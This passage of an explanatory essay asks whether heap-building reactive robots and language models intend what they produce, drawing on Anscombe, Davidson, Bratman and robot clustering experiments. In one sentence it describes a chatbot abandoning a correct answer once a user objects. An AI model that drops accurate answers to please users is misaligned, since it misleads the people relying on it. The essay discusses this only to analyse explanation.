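# Do Simple Robots and Language Models Intend What They Produce? Reactive Machines and the Intentional Stance

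## What is being asked when we ask whether a machine intends something

A small wheeled robot drives around a room scattered with wooden cubes. Its program does little more than turn it away from obstacles. After a while, most of the cubes are in a few heaps, and an onlooker says the robot wanted to tidy up.

The onlooker's remark belongs to what philosophers call folk psychology, the everyday habit of explaining behaviour by what someone thinks and wants. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walked to the fridge because Sydney thought there was beer in it and wanted one. The habit works well on people, and we easily extend it to pets, cars and thermostats. Engineers have built heap-making robots since the 1990s, and language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now raise the same puzzle on a much larger scale. A language model writes essays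 and apologies by a rule that mentions neither, and people also say that it thinks, wants, understands and means to help.

Philosophers of mind and action debate whether such remarks are right. A fair amount of their disagreement comes from words that have two senses, especially "intentional".

### Being about something and meaning to do something

In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something. Franz Brentano introduced the idea to modern philosophy in the late nineteenth century, and the word comes from the Latin verb *tendere*, which suggests aiming, as with a bow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intentionality*, beliefs, hopes, loves and hatreds all have it. Intentions have it too, but they also play a distinctive part in bringing about actions, so "intention" and "intentionality" need to be distinguished.

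A state of mind has intentionality if it is about something, but it need not be an intention. A woman who reads the forecast and believes it will rain on Saturday has a belief about Saturday's weather, but that belief doesn't commit her to doing anything. Her neighbour, who intends to repaint the fence on Saturday, has committed himself to doing it, so he buys the paint and turns down a lunch invitation.

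"Intentional" means "done on purpose" in "intentional action", but in "intentional stance" it refers more widely to mental states that are about something, such as beliefs and desires. "Intentional stance" is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with such states. So evidence that a machine has inner states about cubes is not enough to show that it intends to do anything with them.

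An intention is a commitment to bringing about an outcome, and it guides what the agent does. Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), introduced the subject under three heads, which the neighbour can illustrate. He has an intention for the future (to paint the fence), he buys paint with the further intention of painting it, and on Saturday he paints it intentionally. Philosophers still argue about which of these is basic. Commitment separates intending from wanting, however strong the want. A person can long for a cigarette all afternoon without having decided to smoke one, so intention is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* (2009) puts it, more than predominant desire.

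Anscombe proposed that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. An agent who answers "For no particular reason" still accepts the question, while one who answers "I did not know I was doing that" rejects it. The test must be applied to each description of an action separately, because an agent may know of the action under only some of its descriptions. Someone who shuts a window may also be waking the baby without knowing it. Donald Davidson built a general account of action on this idea. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy words it, an action is something an agent does that was "intentional under some description". The robot's movements also have at least two descriptions, "turning away from an obstacle" and "building a heap", and the onlooker's remark concerns the second.

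Many philosophers think a person can do something intentionally without intending it. Suppose a man is paid to pump water into the cistern of a house, learns that the water is poisoned, and goes on pumping. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he poisons the household intentionally although he never intended the harm. Anscombe, who invented the case, drew the line differently. If the man replies that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job, he has not given the kind of answer by which she defines intentional action. Even on the encyclopedia's broader account, an unintended result counts as intentional only if the agent foresaw or desired it and it followed from something the agent did intend.

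### Belief, desire and understanding

To believe something is to take it to be true, which doesn't require thinking about it. Most people believe that they have heads, but they rarely think about it. Philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, a state directed at a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) gives the general form "S A that P", where S is a subject, A an attitude and P a proposition. For example, Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, and someone else may doubt or fear that it does.

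The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* distinguishes beliefs, which are true if the world is as the believer takes it to be, from desires, which are satisfied if the world comes to be as the person wants it. If I believe there is no milk at home but a bottle is standing behind the juice, my belief is false. If I want milk and don't get any, my desire is unsatisfied, but it can't be false.

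Desire is harder to define, and the choice of theory matters to whether the robot has any. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009), the most widely held kind of theory ties desire to action. In its simplest version, an organism desires *p* if it is disposed to act so as to bring about *p*. If this applies to machines too, the robot desires heaps, since it is disposed to move in ways that bring heaps about. A well-known problem with this version is that it implies a woman who stutters wants to stutter, because she is disposed to, which is absurd. The usual repair is to require that the organism be disposed to take whatever actions it *believes* are likely to bring about *p*. Someone who wants a mango will go to the fridge, go to the shop, or ask a friend, depending on where she thinks mangoes are. On this version, nothing can want a heap unless it also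 has beliefs about how heaps come about.

Some rival theories of desire connect it with pleasure, and others with things appearing good. Timothy Schroeder identifies it with using representations to drive reward-based learning, so on his theory a creature that can neither move nor feel could still have desires. Two people with different theories of desire can therefore agree on every other fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it wants anything.

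Understanding is a grasp of how things are connected. I can know that it is raining just by looking, without knowing why. To understand why the coffee spilled, I have to connect the spill with my knee and the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021) also reports Henk de Regt's distinction between understanding something and feeling that one understands it; either can occur without the other. People usually ask whether the machine really understands, but the same question applies to the person watching it. An onlooker who says "It wanted to tidy up" may feel that they understand what the robot did without any grasp of how the heaps arose.

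### Machines that react and machines that plan

For a long time, the standard way to design an intelligent robot was to have it sense the world, build a model of it, plan with the model, and then act. A tidying robot designed this way would record where each cube lies, work out where each one should go, and compute a route, so it would contain a description of the finished heap before it moved any cubes.

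The recipe worked poorly when the robot's surroundings changed. In *LLMs and the Human Condition*, Wallis (2024) recalls that cats and people move about and make the map inaccurate, and that early robot footballers waited for the ball to stop before deciding what to do. In the late 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks dropped the planning stage. According to *Mind Reading at Work* (2021), units called "behaviours" in Brooks's robots connect sensing to action in a continuous process, and any reasoning only stimulates, inhibits or adjusts those units.

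In a reactive system, rules determine the action from the present input, with little or no memory and no model of the result. Wallis's example is the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which wanders at random, bumps into a chair and turns away. The floor gets clean, although nothing in the machine represents a clean floor. Newer models map the room, so the example fits the early ones best. Reactive systems can also produce words. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, used if-then rules to turn what a person typed into a reply, and people found it quite engaging.

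Wallis denies that people can be neatly separated from reactive systems, and offers making lunch as evidence. Hunger led Wallis to the fridge, the sight of the handle prompted a pull, and the sight of a packet of gnocchi, then the pan and the tap, prompted most of the remaining steps. Asked afterwards, Wallis would cite beliefs and goals, but at the time the mechanism seemed reactive. Wallis goes on to claim that humans make most of their decisions this way. One lunch is weak evidence for so broad a claim, and the paper proposes it as a model without testing it. Still, Wallis's walk to the fridge is the same as Sydney's, and the example makes it seem less necessary to explain that walk by belief and desire.

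The look of a behaviour also doesn't reveal the mechanism that produces it. Pfeifer and Gómez (2005), in *Interacting with the real world*, include among their design principles for robots that one must always ask whose perspective a description takes (the agent's, the observer's or the designer's), and that complex behaviour does not imply a complex mechanism. One of their examples is the passive dynamic walker, a pair of mechanical legs that walks down a slope with no motor or controller. It relies on wide feet, soft heels and swinging arms, but as a result it can only walk down slopes of certain angles.

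### How a language model produces text

A language model is an artificial neural network, a very large arrangement of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next, which Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write as

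P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁).

After "To be or not to", the network should give the token "be" a high probability. The software then picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the network again. A page of text takes hundreds of these rounds. The procedure has no separate step that determines what the whole page will say. Only experiments on the trained network can show whether it works some of that out internally.

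The weights come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the network over text that often amounts to trillions of words, and an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the network's predictions of the next token. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given a question, it may produce several more questions. In the second stage, posttraining, developers train the model further on examples of prompts with good responses. People then rank alternative responses, usually for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and further training shifts the model towards the higher-ranked kind.

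A model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, but its context changes from one conversation to another. The context is all the text the network receives on a given round: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any documents, and the words the model has already produced. A chatbot can refer back to the beginning of a conversation because that text is still in the context.

The most advanced models go through a stage of posttraining that matters for questions about intention, because it teaches them to write out their reasoning before they answer. Since this text joins the context, later steps can build on earlier ones, and the model can solve problems that need more steps in series than a single pass through the network allows. Millière and Buckner advise caution about reading the text as a transcript of thought, because there is evidence that its logical validity can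 be surprisingly unrelated to whether the answer is correct. Researchers have even got better performance from models after training them on nonsensical reasoning.

The other addition is tools. Developers can connect a model to a search engine, a database or a computer's command line, and people call the whole arrangement an agent. When the model's text contains a command, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. A process that produces tokens can therefore edit files, send mail and book flights, so it has lasting effects in the world, as the robot does when it leaves heaps.

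Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that talk of reasoning or wanting is out of place because a language model merely predicts tokens. The inference fails because posttraining optimises the model for things other than prediction, and because the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. A simple training objective is therefore not evidence enough that the mechanism is simple. Pfeifer and Gómez give a related warning from robotics, where complicated behaviour is not evidence enough of a complicated mechanism. In both cases, the mechanism itself has to be examined.

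### Three questions in one remark

Someone who says a robot "wanted to tidy up" can be predicting what it will do, explaining why it does it, or describing what is going on inside it, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

One question is whether attributing an intention to the robot predicts its behaviour. Someone who thinks the robot intends to tidy will expect it to build new heaps after a child has kicked the old ones apart. They may also expect it to stop when the room looks neat, or to use an open toy box by the wall. Anyone can check these expectations by watching and counting, without a theory of mind, and the first may prove right and the others wrong. If another description, such as "it turns away from obstacles", predicts just as much, then saying that the robot intends to tidy does not improve the prediction.

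Another question is whether attributing an intention explains the behaviour or only predicts it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it. An explanation of the heaps should identify what produces them, and therefore what would have to change to prevent them. A mechanistic explanation does this by describing the system's parts, what each part does and how they fit together. A desire might also explain something. Most people think that Sydney's wish for a beer explains the walk to the fridge, whatever the neurons were doing. If a chatbot drops a correct answer as soon as the user objects, "it wants to please" might predict very well when this will happen, but the explanation could still lie in how people ranked responses during posttraining. "Wanting to please" may be a fair name for what that training produced, but that claim needs evidence.

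Whether it is true that a machine intends something depends on what it takes to have a belief or a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. Nobody knows what is inside his head. Some philosophers hold that his pattern of actual and potential behaviour makes it true that he believes a field goal is worth three points. Others hold that he must also have an internal representation with that content, which plays the right role in what he does. The two groups could agree on every prediction about Rudolfo and still disagree about whether he has the belief if a surgeon opened his head and found no such representation.

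An attribution can also be true and nearly useless for prediction. A Muscovite in 1937 who believed that Stalin's purges were wrong but wanted to stay alive behaved much like a neighbour who approved of them. Conversely, a person can accept an attribution as useful while denying that it is true. Millière and Buckner describe a fictionalist view on which pretending that language models have attitudes makes conversation easier without committing anyone to the existence of those attitudes. Some philosophers hold that enough predictive success makes an attribution true. They may be right, but they need an argument for this beyond the predictive success itself.

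## Robots that build heaps without representing them

The robot among the wooden cubes has real counterparts, and the best known are about as simple as the one in the story. In 1996 the roboticists Maris and te Boekhorst published an experiment with small wheeled machines called Didabots, short for "didactical robots", though some writers call them Swiss robots. The paper's title attributes the heaps to "behavioral error", which is fair because the robots gather cubes by failing to avoid some of them.

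### How a robot gathers cubes by avoiding them

Pfeifer and Scheier (1998) explain in *Representation in Natural and Artificial Agents* how a very simple neural network links a Didabot's motors to infrared sensors that respond to nearby objects on its left and right. The network's only rule is that the robot turns right if something stimulates its left sensor, and vice versa. The designers meant this rule for avoiding obstacles. According to Pfeifer and Scheier, the robot contains no representation of cubes, pushing or clusters.

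Suppose such a robot drives across an arena strewn with styrofoam cubes. If a cube lies off to one side, a sensor detects it and the robot turns away. But there is a gap between the sensors straight ahead, so the robot runs into a cube there and pushes it along until another object, such as a second cube, comes close enough on one side to set off a sensor. The robot then turns away and leaves its cube next to the other object. A pair of cubes is more likely than a single cube to make the next robot leave its load there. After about 20 minutes, the cubes stand in a few clusters or along the wall.

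The heaps depend on the blind spot between the sensors. With its sensors moved to the front, the robot usually avoids the cubes and no longer builds heaps, although its neural network is the same. The network alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a robot builds heaps.

Gauci, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Clustering Objects with Robots That Do Not Compute*, add that the cubes could be no wider than the gap between the sensors, which fits this explanation. They also report that a Didabot working alone produced no clusters, which fits less well, since a lone robot should also turn away from one cube and leave another beside it. Perhaps the other robots mattered as obstacles, or in some way the explanation leaves out.

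### Why the heaps merge into one

An earlier experiment, from 1994, better explains why a few large heaps replace many small ones. In *From Local Actions to Global Tasks*, Beckers, Holland and Deneubourg set out 81 pucks, each 4 cm across, in a square arena 2.5 metres wide, and released one to five robots. Each robot had a C-shaped scoop, two infrared sensors that detected obstacles but not pucks, and a switch that closed when the scoop was pushing three or more pucks.

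By default, the robot drove straight ahead. When it met an obstacle, it turned away through a random angle and kept any pucks in its scoop. When the switch closed, it backed up for one second, leaving the pucks behind, and then set off in a random direction.

The runs were similar regardless of the number of robots. Within about ten minutes, most of the pucks lay in small groups. Robots that hit a group at a shallow angle then carried off one or two pucks and left them at other groups, some of which grew quickly. In the last and longest phase, two or three large clusters exchanged pucks until only one remained. The researchers had not expected a single cluster, because the switch responds the same way to three pucks as to thirty, so no robot can favour the larger cluster.

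Beckers and colleagues used geometry to explain why larger clusters gain more pucks and lose fewer. A robot can remove a puck only by grazing the edge of a cluster. If it hits the cluster more squarely, the switch closes and the robot drops any pucks it was pushing. Robots travel in random straight lines, so the chance of a square hit rises with the cluster's radius, and the radius of a round cluster rises with the square root of the number of pucks in it. A cluster of 36 pucks is twice as wide as a cluster of 9, so robots pushing two pucks will add to it about twice as often. The strip at the edge where a robot can graze the cluster also gets slightly narrower as the cluster grows.

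In 1999, Holland and Melhuish, in *Stigmergy, Self-Organization, and Sorting in Collective Robotics*, turned this into a short general argument. Let G(n) be the rate at which a cluster of n objects can expect to grow, after subtracting its losses. G(n) increases with n. The total number of objects is fixed, so one cluster's gain is another's loss, and the rates for all k clusters add up to zero:

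G(n₁) + G(n₂) + … + G(nₖ) = 0.

If the clusters differ in size, the smallest must have a negative growth rate and the largest a positive one. The smallest tends to shrink until it disappears, then the next smallest does the same, and so on until one is left. If two clusters are equal in size, neither has an advantage by this argument, and in Holland and Melhuish's experiments such pairs could last for many hours on opposite sides of the arena.

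This kind of coordination, in which agents respond to changes that earlier actions left in the environment, is called stigmergy. The biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the term in 1959 to describe how termites build. Termites first drop mud balls at random, but they are more likely to drop one where others already lie, so columns and eventually arches form without any termite directing the work. Holland and Melhuish also count as stigmergy cases in which earlier changes affect the result of an action but not the choice of action. For example, ruts left by earlier cars on a muddy track may pull a car off the course its driver steers, and the car then deepens the ruts.

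Stigmergy lets robots work together without communicating, but adding robots helps only up to a point. Beckers and colleagues found that the average time to gather all the pucks fell as they went from one robot to three, then rose with four and five. Robots that meet spend about four seconds avoiding each other, and if they meet beside a cluster, they may destroy it as they turn. In a separate 20-minute test, a fourth robot added 20 minutes of working time but also about 100 extra encounters, which took up more than 13 of those minutes. They did only three runs for each number of robots, so the exact optimum is uncertain.

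After the robots had gathered the pucks into a single cluster, they kept taking the odd puck away and bringing it back, because they could not detect that the task was complete. An onlooker who expected them to stop once the room was tidy would therefore be wrong. We should not conclude much from this about wanting, though, since ants that collect their dead into piles also continue after the piles have formed.

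The team could also influence where the heap formed. When they put a saucer in the arena, three robots built the cluster around it in 126 minutes. The team then put in a large plate and a saucer together to see which one the pucks would collect around. After 300 minutes, the plate sat on top of a cluster containing most of the pucks, and the robots were gradually moving the saucer towards it. An onlooker could easily have attributed a motive to the robots here too.

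### Sorting by accident

Holland and Melhuish repeated the clustering experiment with bigger robots and with Frisbees instead of pucks. Ten robots took 8 hours and 25 minutes to get 40 of the 44 Frisbees into one cluster. They were slow partly because they had great difficulty removing Frisbees from medium-sized clusters, so the researchers changed the rules to make the clusters looser.

The Frisbees were of two kinds, plain and ring-patterned, and a robot could detect which kind was in its gripper. If a robot pushing a ring Frisbee ran into another Frisbee, it left the ring Frisbee there, as before. If it was pushing a plain Frisbee, it dragged that Frisbee back by 2.6 Frisbee diameters before leaving it.

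The robots began to sort the Frisbees, which the researchers had not expected. After 7 hours 35 minutes, six robots had produced a dense core of 17 ring Frisbees. Another 4 rings and 11 plain Frisbees were packed around it, and the rest were scattered more loosely. Four repetitions gave a similar pattern, although some plain Frisbees got trapped among the rings. The times ranged from 2 hours 45 minutes to more than 25 hours.

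The explanation is again geometric. Robots reach a cluster from outside, so they push Frisbees inwards. They leave a ring Frisbee where it stops but move a plain one part of the way back out. The robots have no memory and no sense of where they are, and all they detect about a Frisbee is its type.

Other trials also contradicted Holland and Melhuish's expectations. When they made the robots pull Frisbees back at random, regardless of type, they expected a loose, drifting group but got a tight cluster after 15 hours and 15 minutes. They also tried to separate the rings by having the robots release plain Frisbees immediately. This seemingly easy method took a more complicated set of rules and produced no single cluster in 18 hours. The results depended on the grippers, the Frisbees and the arena as well as the rules, and Holland and Melhuish could not predict them even though they had written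 the rules.

### A search for robots that build heaps

Gauci and colleagues specified the result and had a computer search for a controller that would produce it. Each robot has one forward-looking sensor that distinguishes between nothing, an object, and another robot, but doesn't measure distance. The robots can't store earlier readings or do arithmetic, so the entire controller is six numbers, the speeds of the left and right wheels for each of the three readings.

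The search imitated evolution. In each of 1,000 generations, it tested ten sets of six numbers in simulation and used the best ones to generate the next ten. Each set received the score

U = Σ t · u(t),

where u(t) measures how scattered the objects are at time step t. It is the sum of the squared distances of the objects from their common centre, scaled by the size of the objects. A low score is better. Multiplying by t makes scatter count for more later in the run, so the search favours controllers that end with a compact heap and get there quickly.

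Robots with the selected numbers move to the outside of the group of objects and circle it, nudging an object inwards each time they touch one. Sometimes they move further out to bring in a stray object. In ten trials with 5 physical robots and 20 cylinders, the largest cluster contained an average of 86.5% of the cylinders after ten minutes.

In simulation, the robots sometimes missed objects that started far from the others. They coped with quite a lot of sensor error, but when the sensor misread between 50% and 70% of the things it pointed at, they left the objects more scattered than at the start.

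The search selected these robots' six numbers because they scored well on a formula that measures how compact the heap is, whereas heaps played no part in the origin of the Didabots' avoidance rule. But a robot that uses the six numbers does not calculate the score and has no record of what a heap looks like.

### The boxes the robots came in

The iRobot Create is a small wheeled robot that comes with a demonstration program. *Robot Spatial Distribution and Boundary Effects Matter in Puck Clustering* (Kim, Song and Shell, 2011) describes a video from the Autonomy Lab at Simon Fraser University in which Creates running this program cluster the square boxes they were shipped in. The video shows 36 robots, according to *Self-Organized Clustering of Square Objects by Multiple Robots* (Song, Kim and Shell).

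Kim and colleagues' experiments with Creates suggest why this happens. One box was too light to press the robot's bumper, but two were heavy enough, so a robot would push one box until it hit another and then turn away.

Heaps that look much alike can have very different origins. Beckers and colleagues wanted a heap and designed the scoop and the switch to get one. Gauci and colleagues also wanted a heap, but used a search to choose the controller. Whoever wrote the Create's demonstration program was presumably not thinking about cardboard boxes. An onlooker could not discover this history by watching the robots, and whether it matters to what a machine intends depends on what intending requires.

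### Objects stuck against the wall

Walls cause trouble in most of these experiments. Some of the Didabots' cubes ended up along the wall, and Song and colleagues note that Maris and te Boekhorst counted those as "lost". A wall acts much like a very large cluster, because robots easily leave things against it and have difficulty removing them. Beckers and colleagues avoided the problem with a flexible wall that let the scoop get behind the pucks.

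Square boxes make clustering at the wall worse because they lie flat against it. Most of the clusters in the Create video formed there. Kim and colleagues did three 90-minute runs with a simple rule of driving straight and turning at random after a bump. Clusters formed early in the middle of the arena but soon broke up, and by the end only clusters at the wall remained.

The same researchers got the boxes off the wall by having the robots follow the wall and strike the boxes at the corners, which twisted them loose. Some robots then headed into the middle, while others kept returning to the wall. With two robots of the first kind and three of the second, all three runs produced a single large cluster in the middle.

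Holland and Melhuish instead produced heaps at the wall on purpose. They programmed each robot to keep its Frisbee with probability p when it reached the wall, and otherwise to leave it there. With p = 1, the cluster formed in the middle. With p = 0.5, the Frisbees ended up all around the edge without forming a cluster, and with p = 0.8, most of them formed one large cluster against the wall. With p = 0.88, four of six runs ended with a cluster at the wall and two with one in the middle.

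They then got the robots to build heaps at the wall without programming them to leave Frisbees there. They disconnected two of the three forward sensors and put translucent tape over the third, so that a robot detected the wall only if it approached fairly directly. In all three trials, 40 Frisbees ended up in a cluster against the wall. If an onlooker had described the original robots as wanting a heap in the middle of the room, altering the sensors would have changed that apparent wish.

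### The observer's description and the robot's mechanism

Pfeifer and Scheier discuss such cases as the frame-of-reference problem. Their main point is that an observer's description of behaviour does not describe the mechanism that produces it. "Tidying up" describes what happens to the cubes over 20 minutes, but the Didabot's mechanism only turns it away from whatever stimulates a sensor. So one cannot infer from the tidying that the robot contains a tidying mechanism. *Teaching Powerful Ideas With Autonomous Mobile Robots* similarly describes how robots can "clean up without knowing about it".

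This rules out an inference about the robot's internal workings, but it doesn't by itself show that the robot has no wish to tidy up. That would follow if a wish had to be a certain kind of internal mechanism, which some philosophers deny.

Pfeifer and Scheier add that the internal mechanism alone can't explain behaviour, because behaviour results from the interaction between a system and its surroundings. They use Herbert Simon's example of an ant walking home across a beach, which also illustrates Pfeifer and Gómez's point about complex behaviour and simple mechanisms. The ant takes a very complicated path around pebbles, rocks and puddles, but it may be doing little more than turning away from obstacles. If it were a hundred times larger and followed the same rules, it would walk almost straight home, since the pebbles would no longer be obstacles. Conversely, moving a hand in a straight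 line looks simple but takes complex processing.

The rule for a real ant is itself an observer's proposal, and Pfeifer and Scheier acknowledge an unresolved dispute about where description ends and mechanism begins. The Didabot is an easier case because someone built its mechanism, so observers don't have to guess it from the heaps.

People had built and imagined such machines long before the Didabots. Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2018), in *Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition*, call Grey Walter the pioneer of the approach. Walter's mid-twentieth-century electronic "tortoises" had only a minimal "brain" but responded to light much as some animals do. Valentino Braitenberg later designed a series of two-wheeled vehicles, the simplest with sensors connected directly to the motors. Hoffmann and Pfeifer also stress that purely reactive machines cannot learn from experience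 or predict what will happen next.

*Understanding Behaviour from the Ground Up* (Motz, Goldstein and Smith, 2012) describes two of Braitenberg's vehicles. Each has two light sensors that slow its wheels as the light gets stronger. In one vehicle, each sensor slows the wheel on its own side, so the vehicle turns towards a lamp, approaches it and stays there. In the other, each sensor slows the opposite wheel, so the vehicle comes to rest facing away from the lamp, and often races off towards another light. The vehicles differ only in their wiring, though people might describe the first as truly in love and the second as promiscuous.

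Motz and colleagues also showed an introductory psychology class a Lego robot that followed three simple rules to seek light and avoid obstacles. Before the students knew the rules, they described it as afraid of the dark, confused and happy, among other things. The demonstration encouraged these descriptions, since the robot had large eyes that did nothing and the class was labelling "what he was doing". It is therefore better evidence that people readily use such words when encouraged than that they would use them unprompted.

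The students then built robots of their own, all with the same program. Some seemed "smart" and got around the obstacles for most of the trial, while others seemed "dumb" and often needed help. The robots differed only in how they moved and where the students had put the sensors.

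## What it takes to intend an outcome

Someone who sweeps leaves into a corner usually intends to make a pile, but a wind that blows them there does not. A heap-building robot has a controller and motors, which makes it more like the sweeper, but like the wind, it has nothing in it that represents the heap. To decide which it resembles more, we need to know what the sweeper has that the wind lacks. Elizabeth Anscombe looked at what an agent could say about an action, Donald Davidson at what caused the action, and Michael Bratman at how it fits into the agent's plans. Computer scientists have since proposed tests of what an agent would do if circumstances were different, and some philosophers look at the history that gave a thing its purpose.

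### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe tests whether an action is intentional by asking whether the question "Why?" applies to it. The test depends on distinguishing reasons from causes. Someone who explains a broken cup with "because I was startled" has answered a "Why?" question, but only with a cause. Anscombe conceded that the distinction is not always sharp, since "because he told me to" can give either a reason or a cause.

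People can usually say what they are intentionally doing without having to find out. A woman writing a letter knows what she is writing without watching her hand, though she has to look to see whether the ink is smudging. Anscombe compared this knowledge to a shopping list. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list has butter on it and he buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes down butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list.

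An intention, like the man's list, sets a standard that the action can fail to meet. When a Didabot leaves a cube against the wall, an onlooker may think it has made a mistake, but nothing in the robot sets such a standard, and the robot has only failed to do what the onlooker expected.

Anscombe also noticed that a person can't do one thing in order to bring about another while accepting that it won't work. If I am stirring a sauce to thicken it and you convince me that stirring never thickens this sauce, I may go on stirring, but no longer with the intention of thickening it. The later counterfactual tests develop much the same idea.

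Anscombe did not rule out intention in animals, although a requirement to answer questions would seem to. *Intention* discusses animals, and *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It* (2020) quotes Anscombe's remark that they can have intentions "though lacking any distinct expression of intention". The example is a cat stalking a bird. According to *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on animals* (2017), Martin Gustafsson reads this as a different kind of intention from ours, one that exists only in the stalking. A car about to stop also shows signs of what it will do next, but it has no intention at all.

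It is harder to say what separates the cat from the car, since neither can talk. We naturally say that the cat crouches in order to catch the bird, and people describe robots in this way just as naturally, so we can't tell from such descriptions whether robots intend outcomes.

### Causes of the right kind

Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) explains acting for a reason in terms of two attitudes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these are a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that the action in question is of that kind. For example, a man opens a window because he wants to let in some air and believes that opening it will do so.

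Intending an outcome takes more than a desire for it and a belief about how to get it. A man may want air and know that opening the window would let it in, yet open it only to shout to a friend. Davidson argued that causing the action is what makes the wish for air the man's reason for acting, rather than just a reason he had.

The desire and belief must also cause the action in the right way, as Davidson's best-known counterexample shows. A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He believes he could do so by loosening his hold. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His desire and belief have caused exactly the movement they would justify, but he didn't let go intentionally.

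Philosophers call this causal deviance, and they disagree about whether anyone can define the right way for attitudes to cause a movement without mentioning intention again. One proposal is that the attitudes must keep guiding the movement while it happens. The climber's wish doesn't meet this condition, because it started the movement but didn't control it afterward.

On Davidson's account, whether the robot intends the heap depends on whether it has beliefs and desires. If those must be internal states that represent the heap, a Didabot has none that could cause its pushing. If a suitable pattern of behaviour is enough for belief, the answer is less clear.

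Davidson first thought that an intention was not a separate state of mind. He later gave up this view because a person can intend to write a book review without having opened the book, so there may be an intention before there is any action to explain. He then identified the intention with an unconditional judgement that the action is desirable. Bratman objected that people can choose between two options without thinking either one better. A driver who considers two routes equally good can still settle on one, and Davidson's theory does not account for this choice.

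### Plans that shape later decisions

For Bratman, an intention is a commitment that people carry forward and reason from. Suppose I intend to be in Leeds on Friday evening. I now need to work out how to get there. I also have a reason to rule out dinner in London that night. And I will keep track of how my plan is going, so if my train is cancelled, I will look for another one. I could have a strong desire to be in Leeds without doing any of this.

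These three roles matter in practice because people can't deliberate about everything at the moment of acting, and they need to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves. Intentions help only if they stay fairly stable and fit together, so Bratman held that a rational person's intentions must be consistent with one another and with what the person believes.

Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990) turned the three roles into a formal theory for artificial agents. Its central idea is a persistent goal, which an agent keeps until it believes the goal has been achieved, has become impossible or no longer matters. Beckers's robots have nothing like a persistent goal, since they can't tell when the heap is finished.

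Bratman's theory fits long projects better than quick actions. I can wave to someone intentionally without having planned to, and it is not obvious that the wave plays any of the three roles. A robot that fails Bratman's test may therefore still have some kind of purpose, even if it lacks plans.

### Side effects and accidents

Bratman's roles help separate what someone intends from what they merely expect. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman compares two bombers who both expect their bombs to kill the children in a school. One wants to kill the children to terrorise the enemy, while the other wants to destroy the munitions factory next door.

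The terror bomber has to work out how to kill the children. If moving troops into the area would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, the bomber has a reason not to move them, and if the children survive the first attack, the bomber has a reason to try again. None of this is true of the bomber targeting the factory, who would have no reason to go back if the factory were gone and the children alive. For that bomber, the deaths are a foreseen side effect, which doesn't make them excusable. Some legal definitions of intent include nearly certain side effects, so someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money counts as intending the passengers' deaths.

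An outcome can also be a mere result, which the agent neither aims at nor foresees. In a case from Roderick Chisholm, a man is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running him over.

If a Didabot can't foresee anything, its heap can't be a side effect in the sense that the children's deaths are. The heap would be a mere result, like the uncle's death, except that the robot never planned to make a heap.

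### If the action had different effects

The accounts so far depend on states of mind that nobody can observe directly in a machine. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as something that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation. An experimenter could test whether a machine meets this definition.

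Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can choose to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

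and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose that the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has had enough trials to learn this. The two numbers change places, and a mouse that is after the cheese will start going left. It should also switch if the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so bad that it usually slips the wrong way.

A further experiment shows whether the mouse cares about the cheese or about the square. If being on the right was only a means to the cheese, the mouse should stop adjusting to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese.

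Kenton and colleagues contrast this with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow as well as anything could, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat most trained AI systems the same way, because the policy is fixed after training, but training in a different environment would have produced a different one. I think this is the most useful idea in the paper for understanding the heap-building robots, because it attributes the sensitivity to outcomes to whatever produced the controller.

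### If the outcome were guaranteed

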